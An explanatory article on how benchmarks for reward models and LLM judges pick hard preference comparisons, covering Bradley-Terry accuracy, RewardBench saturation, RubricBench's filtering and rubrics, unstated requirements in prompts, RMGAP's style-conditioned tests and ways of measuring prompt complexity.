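# How benchmarks select hard preference comparisons: complex prompts, misleading style and reasoning errors

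## Preference pairs, reward models and why easy comparisons stop being useful

A preference benchmark tests systems that grade the writing of large language models. Each item has a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better response. The grader picks a response, and its score is the share of items where its pick matches the label. Developers use graders to train language models and to choose among their outputs, so a grader that favors long answers tends to produce a model that writes them. Benchmarks are meant to expose such weaknesses early. The first benchmarks relied largely on comparisons that strong graders now get right almost every time, and benchmark builders have since started selecting or creating harder ones.

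### The pair and the two kinds of grader

A *preference pair* is a prompt with two responses, one of them labelled better. The better response is called *chosen* and the other *rejected*. The label can come from a human annotator, an automatic check such as a unit test, or another language model. It usually records only which response is better, even when annotators gave finer ratings. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training methods behind chat assistants, describes the common practice of discarding the size of the preference, so that a pair rated 5 and 2 is stored the same way as a pair rated 5 and 4. Many datasets therefore mix pairs of very different difficulty without recording the difference.

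A *reward model* gives a response to a prompt a single numerical score, called the reward. Engineers usually build one from an existing language model by adding a small output layer that turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and response into that score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score stands in for a person's opinion. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes a response, and the reward model scores it. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting version. Lambert says such runs last thousands or millions of batches, far more text than people could rate by hand.

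*Best-of-N* sampling also uses a reward model but does not train the policy. The policy generates N responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user receives the one with the highest score. If N = 16 and the reward model overrates confident prose, any of the 16 responses written that way could get an inflated score and be selected.

An *LLM judge* is a large language model (LLM) that gives its assessment in writing. The developer gives it instructions, the user's prompt and both responses, and asks which response is better. A widely copied template from the chat evaluation MT-Bench asks for a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or tie. It also tells the judge to ignore the order and length of the responses, presumably because both had influenced judges' verdicts. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that covers both kinds of grader,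 calls reward models of the first sort discriminative and LLM judges generative. A discriminative model typically scores each response separately and gives no reasons, while a judge reads both together and writes an explanation, which may contain errors.

### From scores to accuracy

A reward has no fixed unit. What counts is the gap between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and the standard way of reading that gap is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Write x for the prompt, y_c for the chosen response, y_r for the rejected one and r(x, y) for the reward. The model's probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one is

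$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A reward gap of 0 gives 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the gaps.

Training consists of showing the reward model many labelled pairs and adjusting it to lower the average of this loss:

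$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is close to zero when the chosen response is well ahead, and it keeps growing the further the chosen response falls behind. *Pairwise accuracy*, the usual benchmark score, is cruder. Over a test set D it is

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r) \in D} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y_c) > r(x,y_r)\big]$$

where the indicator 𝟙 equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. For an LLM judge it equals 1 when the verdict names the chosen response. Guessing yields 50%.

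*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of subtle errors and misleading style, shows three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat and the rewards that one 8-billion-parameter model gave them. The first answer correctly says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and receives 4.48. The second wrongly replaces "superposition" with "entanglement" but is otherwise identical, and receives 4.47. The third repeats the error, adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and receives 4.66.

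We can compare the correct answer with each wrong one by treating the scores as Bradley-Terry rewards. In the first pair, the gap is 0.01, the probability that the correct answer is preferred is 0.502, and the loss is 0.69. In the second, the gap is −0.18, the probability is 0.455, and the loss is 0.79. Accuracy over the two pairs is 50%, because the correct answer scores higher only in the first. Although the probability in that pair is close to chance, it counts as much toward accuracy as a pair with a gap of 3 would.

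Zhou and colleagues raise a related objection, that pairwise accuracy tests only indirectly whether a reward model rewards the best response. They add a best-of-N test in which the evaluator must rank one winner above every loser in a list. On their helpfulness prompts, GPT-4o, acting as a judge, got 81.5% of pairs and 63.9% of lists right. Most papers on hard comparisons still report pairwise accuracy because it is simple and applies to both kinds of grader.

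### Rubrics

A label records which response is better and leaves out why. A *rubric* supplies part of the reason, as a list of separate criteria that a good response to a particular prompt must meet. Suppose the prompt is "In under 100 words, tell my eight-year-old why the sky is blue." A rubric for it might run:

1. Is the response shorter than 100 words?
2. Does it name the scattering of sunlight in the air as the cause?
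3. Does it avoid words that an eight-year-old would not know?

Only the word limit appears in the prompt as a rule. The other two items follow from what the parent evidently wants. *OpenRubrics* (2025), a method for generating rubrics automatically, similarly separates "hard rules", which capture requirements the user stated, from "principles", which cover broader qualities such as factual accuracy and sound reasoning.

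*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of filtered hard pairs, uses rubrics written by people. Each rubric has two to ten yes-or-no items, and each item checks a single thing. Annotators write the items from the prompt alone, because people who have already read two answers tend to write criteria that favour one of them. An evaluator with such a list can check the responses item by item instead of forming one overall impression, which length and polish can bias.

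### Strong models against weak ones

Before 2024, researchers mostly tested reward models on held-out portions of the datasets used to train them. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the first general benchmark for reward models, reports that accuracy on such sets reaches at most 60 to 70% because human annotators disagree. Lambert and colleagues wanted pairs with a verifiable reason for the preference, such as a bug or a false statement, so that a good reward model could in principle score 100%. They sorted 2,985 pairs into four sections. The last column shows the accuracy of ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the leading open reward model in mid-2024.

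| Section | Pairs | Chosen against rejected | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | strong model against weak model, or highly rated answer against poorly rated one | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | answers with close ratings, and deliberate traps | 76.8 |
| Safety | 740 | refusal against harmful answer, or useful answer against needless refusal | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | correct code or mathematics against faulty versions | 97.3 |

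Much of the Chat section pairs a strong model's response with a weaker model's. In 100 of its pairs, the chosen response comes from GPT-4 Turbo and the rejected one from Alpaca 7B, a far smaller and weaker model. Another 95 set Llama 2 Chat 70B against Guanaco 13B, and 95 more set Tulu 2 70B against one of OpenAI's older models. The remaining 68 use MT-Bench answers with very different ratings, such as 10s against 1s. Building pairs this way takes little work, and the wide gap in quality makes the labels reliable. It also makes the pairs easy to judge.

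Pairing a strong model's response with a weak model's does more than make the comparison easy because, as Liu and colleagues argue, the two models differ in much besides the quality of what they say. The strong model has its own habits of layout, length and phrasing, and an evaluator that has learned those habits can identify the chosen response without checking any of its claims. High accuracy on such pairs could therefore reflect good judgement or only recognition of the strong model's style. Something similar may affect the mathematics pairs in RewardBench, which set reference answers against incorrect solutions by a language model.

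Chat Hard has 37 MT-Bench pairs with close ratings (7 or 8 against 5 or 6) and 419 pairs from LLMBar, an earlier collection of instruction-following comparisons. Of the LLMBar pairs, 319 are adversarial, meaning they were designed to fool LLM judges. In the largest adversarial subset, the rejected response is a fluent answer to a slightly different prompt. Starling-RM-34B, a reward model that scored 96.9% on Chat, scored only 31.3% on this subset. Guessing would give about 50%, so something in these responses consistently leads the model to prefer the wrong one, a problem that its Chat score didn't reveal.

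### Saturation

A benchmark is *saturated* when most of the systems being compared score near its maximum. The Chat section was saturated from the start. In the results of Lambert and colleagues, the eleven highest-ranked open models scored between 96.6% and 99.4% on it, a spread of 2.8 points, or about ten pairs. With 358 pairs, an accuracy near 97% has a standard error of roughly 0.9 points from the choice of pairs alone, so most of the ordering within that range could easily be due to chance. On Chat Hard, the same models scored between 50.7% and 76.8%.

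The rest of the benchmark followed within about a year. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a family of reward models, lists ArmoRM at 90.4 overall. (The 2024 paper gave it 89.0, with a fifth group of older test sets at half weight.) Other open models in the table score up to 95.1, and the two best Skywork-Reward-V2 models score 96.4 and 97.8. The paper also compares the RewardBench scores of 31 open models with their results on seven newer benchmarks. Over the whole range the scores correlate, so RewardBench still separates poor reward models from decent ones. Between about 80 and the low 90s the correlation weakens, and a model that gains points on RewardBench may improve, stay the same or get worse on the newer benchmarks.

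Differences between high RewardBench scores can be misleading. In the same table, an earlier Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters scores 93.1 on RewardBench, while GPT-4o, used as a judge, scores 86.7. But GPT-4o has the higher average across the table's six other benchmarks, 67.7 to 65.1, and does better on four of them. Part of the explanation may be that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data.

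Chat Hard, the hard section of RewardBench, has stayed useful longer than the rest. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), a paper on generating rubrics from a single prompt, still includes it among its tests more than two years after the benchmark's release. The leading models on RewardBench scored 20 points or more lower on its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), though some of that drop comes from choosing among four responses instead of two.

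A useful *hard pair* is one that current evaluators often get wrong even though one response really is better. The second condition is needed because a pair with a wrong label is also hard for every good evaluator. Zhang and colleagues found mostly easy pairs in the existing collections they drew on, and they look for hard pairs using three sources of difficulty. *Input complexity* means that the prompt sets several requirements at once or leaves some of them unstated. *Surface bias* is an evaluator's tendency to favor length, formatting or a confident tone, which makes a pair hard when the worse response has more of these. A *process failure* is an error in the written reasoning behind an answer or a verdict, which can go wrong midway and still reach a conclusion that looks right.

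## How a pool of existing comparisons is filtered into a hard benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built RubricBench by taking preference pairs from public datasets, dropping those that showed no sign of being difficult, and having experts write a rubric for each remaining pair. Filtering takes less work than writing new comparisons, but the benchmark inherits the prompts and responses of its sources and, as far as the paper shows, their labels.

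### Where the pairs come from

The paper lists sources "such as" HelpSteer3, PPE and RewardBench 2, so there may be others. HelpSteer3 is an open, human-labelled preference dataset, which *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes as covering diverse tasks and languages. Its labels record which response people preferred, which may not be the more correct one. For HelpSteer3, Zhang and colleagues cite the article on the original HelpSteer, an earlier dataset, so the reference leads to the wrong data.

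Developers use HelpSteer3 for training as well as testing. *EnGRICH* (2026), a paper on training reward models with human critiques, uses 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs for training and another 1,287 from the validation set for testing. Zhang and colleagues do not say which part their pairs came from. If some came from the training part, a reward model that used HelpSteer3 may already have been trained on the right answers.

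PPE, which *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced, combines human preferences with responses to problems that have a checkable answer.

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to avoid sharing prompts with the tests that developers later run on the finished language model. Many earlier benchmarks borrow their prompts from those tests, so a correlation between the two scores may come partly from the shared prompts. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are real user queries, mostly unreleased ones from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. The team sorted the prompts by quality and topic, using classifiers and manual inspection, and made sure that none overlapped with twenty widely used evaluations. The set shrank from about 3,000 prompts to 1,865. The prompts have since become public, so newer models may have trained on them, including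 any that RubricBench reuses.

The responses come from 20 language models and some human writers. Outside the Ties section, each prompt has one chosen response and three rejected ones. The basis for the label differs a good deal between sections:

| Section | Prompts | Source of the responses | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | ordinary answers, and answers from models told to make subtle errors | two language models agree on accuracy, with spot checks by people |
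| Precise instruction following | 160 | answers to a prompt with an added rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | a program checks the rule, and people check that obeying it did not spoil the answer |
| Math | 183 | ordinary answers | majority vote, then a manual check of every item |
| Safety | 450 | one refusal and three answers that comply | GPT-4o with rubrics, then a manual check of every item |
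| Focus | 495 | one ordinary answer, and three to slightly altered prompts | the method itself, which people checked without checking every item |
| Ties | 102 | several correct answers and several wrong ones | manual check |

Some of these labels are more reliable than others. A program that searches for the letter "u" will hardly ever be wrong, whereas two language models can make the same factual error and so agree on a wrong label. The prompts also vary in difficulty. In Malik and colleagues' results, the leading model picks the right response for 98.4% of the Focus prompts but only 66.3% of the precise instruction-following ones. So even a benchmark that is hard on average contains many easy comparisons that a filter can remove.

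### From four responses to two

An evaluator gets a RewardBench 2 item right only if it ranks the chosen response above all three rejected ones, so random guessing scores 25%. An evaluator that gets each of the three comparisons right 90% of the time would score 90% if its mistakes always fell on the same prompts. It would score only 70% if no two mistakes fell on the same prompt, because each comparison would then be wrong on a different 10% of the items. Evaluators can therefore score much lower on four-way items than on pairs, even if they are just as accurate on each comparison.

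RubricBench uses pairs, so its builders had to convert any four-way item they took. *EnGRICH* pairs the chosen response with each rejected one, which turns the 1,763 prompts outside Ties into 5,289 pairs. A builder could also keep just one rejected response, chosen at random or because it is the longest or the most convincing. Zhang and colleagues do not say which method they used. The choice affects the result, since taking the longest of three rejected responses makes the pair more likely to pass a test for misleading length. Keeping all three counts the same prompt three times, so an evaluator that misreads it may judge all three pairs incorrectly.

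### One sign of difficulty is enough

Zhang and colleagues examine every candidate pair for input complexity, surface bias and process failures. A pair meets the last condition if judge models make at least two distinct errors when they reason about it. The builders drop a pair only if it meets none of the three. Write C, S and F for the three conditions, each of them true or false for pair i. The rule is then

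$$\text{keep}_{\text{any}}(i) = C_i \lor S_i \lor F_i$$

where ∨ means "or". A stricter builder could demand all three at once, with ∧ for "and":

$$\text{keep}_{\text{all}}(i) = C_i \land S_i \land F_i$$

An invented pool of ten pairs shows how far apart the two rules are.

| Pair | Prompt and rejected response | C | S | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital of Australia; the response names Sydney | – | – | – |
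| 2 | "Good morning" in French; the response is in Spanish | – | – | – |
| 3 | Vegetarian dinner for six, under £40, no nuts; the response is a chicken recipe | yes | – | – |
| 4 | Notice to tenants in 50 plain words; the response is 200 words of legal terms | yes | yes | – |
| 5 | Author of *Middlemarch*; the response is a confident page about the wrong writer | – | yes | – |
| 6 | Definition of inflation; the response has neat headings over a wrong definition | – | yes | – |
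| 7 | Probability puzzle; the response gives a plausible wrong fraction | – | – | yes |
| 8 | Bug fix that must keep the interface and add no libraries; the response adds one | yes | – | yes |
| 9 | Monthly loan payment; the response is a tidy table based on the wrong rate | – | yes | yes |
| 10 | Running plan around an injury, a job and a race date; the response is long and ignores the injury | yes | yes | yes |

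The any-of rule keeps eight pairs and the all-of rule keeps one. A compromise that asked for two conditions would keep four.

The gap can be even wider in a larger pool. If each of the three conditions independently holds for 30% of 1,000 pairs, the any-of rule keeps 657 pairs (1 − 0.7³, or 65.7%) and the all-of rule keeps 27 (0.3³, or 2.7%). Real conditions probably overlap more, because a prompt with many requirements encourages long answers and gives a judge more chances to make a mistake. More overlap would bring the two numbers closer together.

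The any-of rule helps a benchmark expose several weaknesses because it keeps pairs that test a single weakness. Pair 5 tests only whether a confident tone misleads an evaluator, and the all-of rule would discard it because the question is simple. Failures on an all-of benchmark would also be harder to explain, since every pair would combine all three kinds of difficulty.

Pair 3 shows the disadvantage. Almost any evaluator can see that a chicken recipe is not vegetarian, but the pair stays because the prompt has four requirements. The complexity condition depends only on the prompt, not on how close the two responses are. A strong model's answer paired with a weak model's, like those in the Chat section of the first RewardBench, could pass if the prompt was complicated enough. The surface condition is based on the responses, but it too only predicts that evaluators will have trouble. Only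 the process-failure condition is based on mistakes that models actually made.

An any-of rule also can't be stricter than its loosest condition. If 60% of a pool counts as complex, the rule keeps at least 60% of the pool, no matter how the builders define the other two conditions.

### The resulting benchmark

RubricBench has 1,147 pairs. Zhang and colleagues give the shares of five domains, and the counts below follow from those shares.

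| Domain | Share (%) | Pairs (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| General chat | 36.5 | 419 |
| Coding | 23.9 | 274 |
| STEM reasoning | 23.8 | 273 |
| Instruction following | 8.8 | 101 |
| Safety | 7.0 | 80 |

The count of 101 instruction-following pairs is uncertain. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) test a rubric-based reward model on two of these domains and count the expected 419 chat prompts, but 123 for instruction following. The RubricBench paper's own results do not fit 101 pairs either. Its highest listed accuracy for instruction following is 88.7%, but 89 correct answers out of 101 would give 88.1% and 90 would give 89.1%. The data or the domain labels may have changed between versions.

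The small domains allow only rough comparisons between evaluators. An evaluator with 50% accuracy on 80 safety pairs has a standard error of about 5.6 points, compared with 2.4 points on 419 chat pairs.

### Writing and checking the rubrics

Nine annotators in three groups worked on the benchmark, including practitioners who know the subject areas and PhD candidates in computer science or related fields. Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the responses. Most rubrics have four to six items. Safety rubrics tend to be slightly shorter, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to violations being easier to pin down.

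One example is the prompt "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", which gives no interest rate. The human rubric checks whether the response identifies that information is missing, avoids calculating from guesses, and asks the user for the missing details. One response asks for the rate, while the other assumes 3% and calculates a figure. The rubric clearly favours the first, but some users would prefer a figure with a stated assumption, so even a yes-or-no rubric depends on someone's judgment of what the user wants.

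Liu and Wang, whose model also writes rubrics from the prompt alone, give another reason for hiding the responses, besides avoiding criteria that favour one of them. Criteria drawn from comparing responses can miss requirements that all of the responses meet or all of them break. If two essays both exceed a word limit, the limit doesn't distinguish them and may be left out of the rubric, even though it would still matter for a third essay.

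A senior reviewer then merges the two drafts, keeping the agreed criteria and removing subjective, ambiguous or inessential ones. This should make the rubrics more reliable, but it might also remove an unusual but correct requirement that only one annotator noticed, which is the kind of requirement a hard benchmark ought to test. Afterwards, the rubrics are checked for contradictions, overlapping items and items with no basis in the prompt.

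The last step consists of spot checks on safety and reasoning tasks, plus a trial of the rubrics on other model responses to make sure they still separate good answers from bad. If annotators rewrite the rubrics that fail this trial, responses can influence the rubrics after all, though these are not the two responses in the pair. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many rubrics changed at any stage or how often the two drafts agreed. The agreement rates of 0.79 and 0.85 in their appendix are for a separate task, deciding whether a machine-written rubric item matches a human one.

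All of these checks apply to the rubrics. The paper doesn't describe relabelling the pairs, so the recorded preferences presumably come straight from the source datasets. This is awkward because the paper's own comparison of benchmarks rates HelpSteer3 as having high-quality annotation, but not PPE or RewardBench 2. Some indirect evidence suggests that most of the labels are correct. Two people judged a random sample of 100 pairs using the human rubrics, and their accuracy against the recorded labels was 92%.

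### Details missing from the paper

Other researchers can test evaluators on the released set, as *Rubricon* (2026), a paper on generating rubrics, does with all 1,147 pairs. Repeating the selection on the same sources or applying it to newer ones is much harder because the March 2026 preprint and its appendix leave out several details.

Zhang and colleagues do not report how many pairs they screened. A co-author writes in a post about the paper that they filtered out easy comparisons "aggressively", but gives no number. Keeping 1,147 of 2,000 pairs would suggest that difficult comparisons are common in existing data, while keeping 1,147 of 40,000 would suggest that they are rare. A team planning a similar benchmark would need to know which is closer.

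The size of the sources makes the gap more puzzling. PPE has 16,038 preference pairs, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), and RewardBench 2 yields another 5,289 if a builder keeps every combination outside Ties. RubricBench is about 5% of that total, and adding HelpSteer3 would make the share smaller. If Zhang and colleagues had screened everything, about 95% of the pairs would have had to fail all three conditions. This seems unlikely, since better formatting in the rejected response is enough for a pair to pass. More likely, they screened a sample or made a further cut that the paper does not describe. The work of writing rubrics may have set the limit, since each one takes two drafts and a review, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that expert annotation restricts the benchmark's size.

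Liu and Wang give a fuller account of their filter, including how strict it was and why pairs failed, though they used it to select training data, not a benchmark. They started with 41,388 preference pairs and kept the 30,310 in which a teacher model's scores agreed with the recorded label. Of the rejected pairs, 74.2% had scores that reversed the label, 19.5% had tied scores and 6.3% had invalid outputs.

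The number of pairs that each RubricBench condition contributed is also missing, which makes the overall score hard to interpret. Assuming for simplicity that no pair belongs to both groups, an evaluator that gets 40% of surface-bias pairs and 80% of complex-prompt pairs right would score 48% on a benchmark with 80% surface-bias pairs and 20% complex-prompt pairs. It would score 72% if those proportions were reversed. The abstract of the version published at ACL in July 2026 mentions complex inputs and surface bias but not process failures. That might mean that few pairs came from the third condition, or process failures might have been omitted only to save space.

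For input complexity, the paper gives examples of stated and implied requirements but no scale, threshold or scoring procedure. Another team would have to decide how many requirements make a prompt complex and which implied ones count. Nearly every prompt implies some requirement, such as that the answer be true and in the user's language. A team that interpreted the criterion loosely could classify most of a pool as complex, and it would keep all of those pairs because a pair has to meet only one criterion to stay.

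Tone poses a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues keep a pair if the rejected response sounds more confident or uses more professional terminology, but they do not say whether people or a language model judged this. To repeat the step, another team would need either the people's instructions and a measure of how often they agreed, or the model's name and prompt, because a different model might classify different responses as confident. The length condition is easier to check. The rejected response must be at least 1.5 times as long as the chosen one, and anyone with the released pairs can count how many meet this threshold after choosing whether to measure length in characters, words or tokens.

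## Prompts with many or unstated requirements

Benchmark builders who select on the prompt look for requests that place many demands on a response, because an evaluator with more to check is presumably more likely to miss something. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this for *IF-RewardBench*, a benchmark of how well judges can tell whether responses follow instructions. They gathered about 24,600 prompts from real applications, existing benchmarks and a language model that wrote more intricate ones. They kept the prompts that a language model scored highly for both quality and complexity, thinned out similar ones, and removed by hand any that were ambiguous or needed highly specialised knowledge, which left 3,978. They then broke each prompt into a checklist of constraints and balanced the collection by the number and type of constraint, which left 2,459. They generated responses only after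 these steps. The final benchmark has 842 prompts, with an average of 5.4 constraints each.

A checklist like this is easy to write when the user has spelled out every constraint. Many users don't.

### Stated and unstated requirements

Zhang and colleagues divide the requirements in a prompt into explicit and implicit ones. Explicit requirements, such as "list three reasons" and "avoid loops", are stated in the prompt, so an evaluator can copy them directly. Their main example of an implicit requirement comes from a request to explain blockchain to grandparents. The prompt does not forbid jargon, but a response full of it would not help the grandparents. Similarly, a walking tour for the elderly needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the user mentions neither.

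The two examples are hard in different ways. A bad walking tour leaves out rest stops, which an evaluator can check for if it takes the walkers' age into account. A bad explanation of blockchain may include all the right facts but use words that the grandparents won't understand.

The following invented pair shows the problem. The prompt is "Write three sentences I can read to my grandparents explaining what a blockchain is."

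Response A: "A blockchain is like a shared notebook that lists who paid whom, and thousands of people each keep a copy. Before anyone adds a new page, the others check that it agrees with what is already written. If somebody secretly changes an old page, their copy no longer matches everyone else's, so the change doesn't count."

Response B: "A blockchain is an append-only ledger replicated across a peer-to-peer network, with each block linked to the previous one by a cryptographic hash. Nodes validate new transactions through a consensus mechanism such as proof of work, so the system needs no central authority. Altering an old block changes its hash and breaks the link to the block after it, which makes tampering evident."

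A rubric written from the prompt alone might have four items:

| Criterion | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Is it three sentences long? | yes | yes |
| Does it convey that many people hold copies of one record? | yes | yes |
| Does it explain why old entries are hard to change? | yes | yes |
| Can someone with no technical background follow it? | yes | no |

Response A is better because of the last item, which appears nowhere in the prompt. An evaluator that checks only the first three items finds a tie and needs another way to break it. Response B is more precise and contains more information, including the hash links and proof of work, so an evaluator could reasonably choose it.

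To choose A, the evaluator must work out who will hear the explanation and what they are likely to know. It must then turn that guess into a criterion, notice that "append-only", "hash" and "consensus mechanism" fail it, and treat the failure as more important than B's extra precision. A mistake at any of these steps leads the evaluator to choose B.

If the prompt is instead "Write three sentences explaining what a blockchain is for my computer science exam," B becomes the better response, though neither response has changed. In the earlier notation, a reward model whose score depends only on the response has r(x, y) = q(y) for some function q, so it scores the same response higher under both prompts. It must therefore get exactly one of the two comparisons wrong, however well q measures general quality.

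Some evidence suggests that models are worse at inferring unstated requirements than at checking them. Zhang and colleagues found that rubrics from five automatic methods contained between 26% and 54% of the items in human rubrics. The method that reached 54% started from general criteria that people had chosen. These figures probably understate the overlap a little, because a machine-written item counted as a match only if it tested the same thing about as narrowly as the human item. They also combine explicit and implicit items, so they do not show that the missing ones were mostly implicit, although the paper interprets them that way.

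Judges seem to check style requirements reasonably well when the requirements are written out for them. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave judges single requirements to check against real model responses. Three of four judges were slightly more accurate on style requirements than on requirements overall. GPT-4o, for example, was 74.7% accurate on style and 71.2% overall. But Wen and colleagues found style constraints harder to verify than objective ones.

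Models that write answers also miss unstated requirements. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial research agents, which search the web and write long reports, on 101 tasks with 2,593 expert-written criteria. Some criteria were implicit, meaning the prompt didn't state them. One is that an explanation of a medical treatment should mention side effects or costs. In an average task, implicit criteria accounted for 45 to 49% of an agent's failures and explicit ones for 24 to 29%. Part of the difference may come from how many criteria of each type the tasks had.

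### RMGAP: the same responses under different prompts

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether reward models change their ranking when the user wants a different style, as in the blockchain example. To test this, Zhou and Li wrote the responses first and the final prompts afterwards.

They started with 5,551 prompts from seven public datasets and cut them to 3,371 by removing duplicates, prompts not in English, and prompts that assign the model a role, which would already suggest a style. For each remaining prompt, they chose four style profiles, each setting formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure on a five-point scale. Any two profiles for the same prompt had to differ by a total of at least 8 out of 20 possible points. Language models from a pool of seven then wrote a response to fit each profile.

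Next, a language model read all four responses and wrote a new request for each, describing a situation in which that response would be the best of the four. Two paraphrases of each request then tested whether wording alone changed the ranking. After quality checks, the benchmark had 1,097 instances, each with four responses and twelve prompts.

One instance about armed robbery pairs a terse, formal response with a request for a precise, objective definition from someone preparing legal documents, and a long, chatty response with a request to explain the crime to teenagers at a community safety workshop.

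Each response is the right answer to one request and a wrong answer to the other three. The evaluator compares any two responses, A and B, once under A's request and once under B's, so if it always prefers A, it gets exactly one of these comparisons right. An evaluator that ignores the prompt, for example by always preferring longer or more formal text, therefore scores exactly 50% on pairs and 25% when it has to choose the best of four.

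Zhou and Li tested 24 configurations of 15 models, prompting some models in several ways. The results below are averages over four domains: chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Consistency is the share of cases in which the complete ranking of four responses is the same for all three phrasings of a request.

| Evaluator | Pairs (%) | Best of four (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97 | 49.16 | 57.95 |
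| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four at once | 69.77 | 49.27 | 16.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four at once | 67.83 | 46.75 | 10.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, scoring each response separately | 52.51 | 29.15 | 42.26 |

The highest pairwise accuracy, 69.97%, and the highest best-of-four accuracy, 49.27%, belong to different models. The first of them is a member of the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, whose two best models score above 96% on the original RewardBench. Qwen3-235B does about as well at picking responses, but its ranking changes with the wording of the request in five cases out of six. (The consistency test is strict, since swapping the two worst responses counts as a change.)

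RM-Mistral-7B, an older reward model, scores 50.01% on pairs and 25.15% on best of four, the scores it would get by ignoring the prompt or guessing. The lowest scores are harder to interpret. Llama-3.1-8B gets only 30% of pairs right when it marks each response separately from 1 to 10. Zhou and Li count a tie as an error, and whole-number marks probably produce many ties, so the low score may reflect the marking scale more than the model's grasp of style.

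RMGAP is meant to keep correctness constant and vary only the style. For the 225 of its 1,097 instances that involve mathematics or code, Zhou and Li checked this automatically by comparing final answers and running programs. For the rest, language models rated how closely the four responses agreed in meaning, and people inspected a random 20% of instances. Some differences in content remained. In the armed robbery example, the formal response says that the crime involves "a firearm or other deadly weapon", while the chatty one says a toy gun can be enough. An evaluator could prefer the formal response for a legal document because of that difference, without considering tone.

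Users also state much of the style they want in their requests. The lawyer asks for a "precise, objective" definition, and the workshop organiser wants something conversational and easy to understand. These descriptions are close to the labels in the style profiles, so much of the benchmark tests preferences that the user has stated. Removing such phrases and leaving only the description of the audience would make the benchmark more like the blockchain example, and presumably even harder.

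### Ways of measuring complexity

The simplest measure is the number of constraints in a prompt. The count is easy to repeat once people agree on what one constraint is, but it weights all constraints equally, so "use fewer than 100 words" adds as much as "make it suitable for a grieving family."

A count also shows little about how the constraints fit together, so Wen and colleagues record whether they apply side by side, in sequence or only under some condition. "Reply in French, and use a table" has two parallel constraints. "If the customer is in France, reply in French, and otherwise use a table" has about the same number, but an evaluator must first work out which one applies.

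BenchBuilder, an automatic pipeline from 2024, selects prompts using broader criteria. Its developers used it to choose the prompts for Arena-Hard, a benchmark of chat models, from conversations collected through a public website. A language model checked each prompt for seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. Prompts with more of these qualities scored higher, so a specialised technical question could score well without containing many requirements. RMGAP takes its chat prompts from Arena-Hard.

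Sharma and colleagues replaced the single score with three, each with fixed boundaries.

| Axis | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual breadth: topics or sources to combine | 1 | 2 to 5 | more than 5 |
| Logical nesting: reasoning steps that depend on one another | 1 | 2 to 3 | 4 or more |
| Exploration: important factors left unspecified | none | 1 to 2 | 3 or more |

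The third axis, exploration, can rate a prompt highly when a constraint count would rate it as simple. In one example, a user wants to move into a career with good growth prospects and asks what to think about. The request states almost no constraints, but it is difficult to answer well because the user gives no information about their skills, savings or location. The scheme therefore puts the prompt at the highest level of exploration.

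The research agents did somewhat worse as the levels rose. From the lowest to the highest level of nesting, Gemini's score fell from 71.9 to 66.1, OpenAI's from 69.1 to 64.9 and Perplexity's from 59.3 to 55.9. Sharma and colleagues describe the effect of breadth as less steep, but Gemini's and OpenAI's scores fell more in total on that axis, by about 6.5 points each. These scores don't measure how well anyone judges the reports, since a task can be hard to answer but easy to grade, such as a long calculation with a known result.

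For tasks in which a model calls external tools, such as a flight search, the reference answer gives another way to measure complexity. Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Critique Them All*, used one to select training pairs for ToolRM, a family of reward models that judge tool use. Let C* be the list of tool calls in the reference answer and c*ᵢ the i-th call. The score is the number of calls plus the total number of arguments passed to them:

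$$S_{\text{complex}} = |C^*| + \sum_{i=1}^{|C^*|} |\text{arguments}(c_i^*)|$$

The correct response to a travel request might search for flights by origin, destination and date, then book a hotel by city, arrival date, number of nights and number of guests. With two calls and seven arguments in total, it would score 9. Li and colleagues favoured pairs with higher scores but discarded any above 50, because the model they were training would too often fail to finish its attempts at such tasks.

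Anyone with the reference answers can reproduce the score exactly, which is not true of a language model's rating of a prompt's complexity. The score is still crude, because one call with eight arguments also scores 9, and an argument copied from the request counts as much as one the model has to work out from an earlier result.

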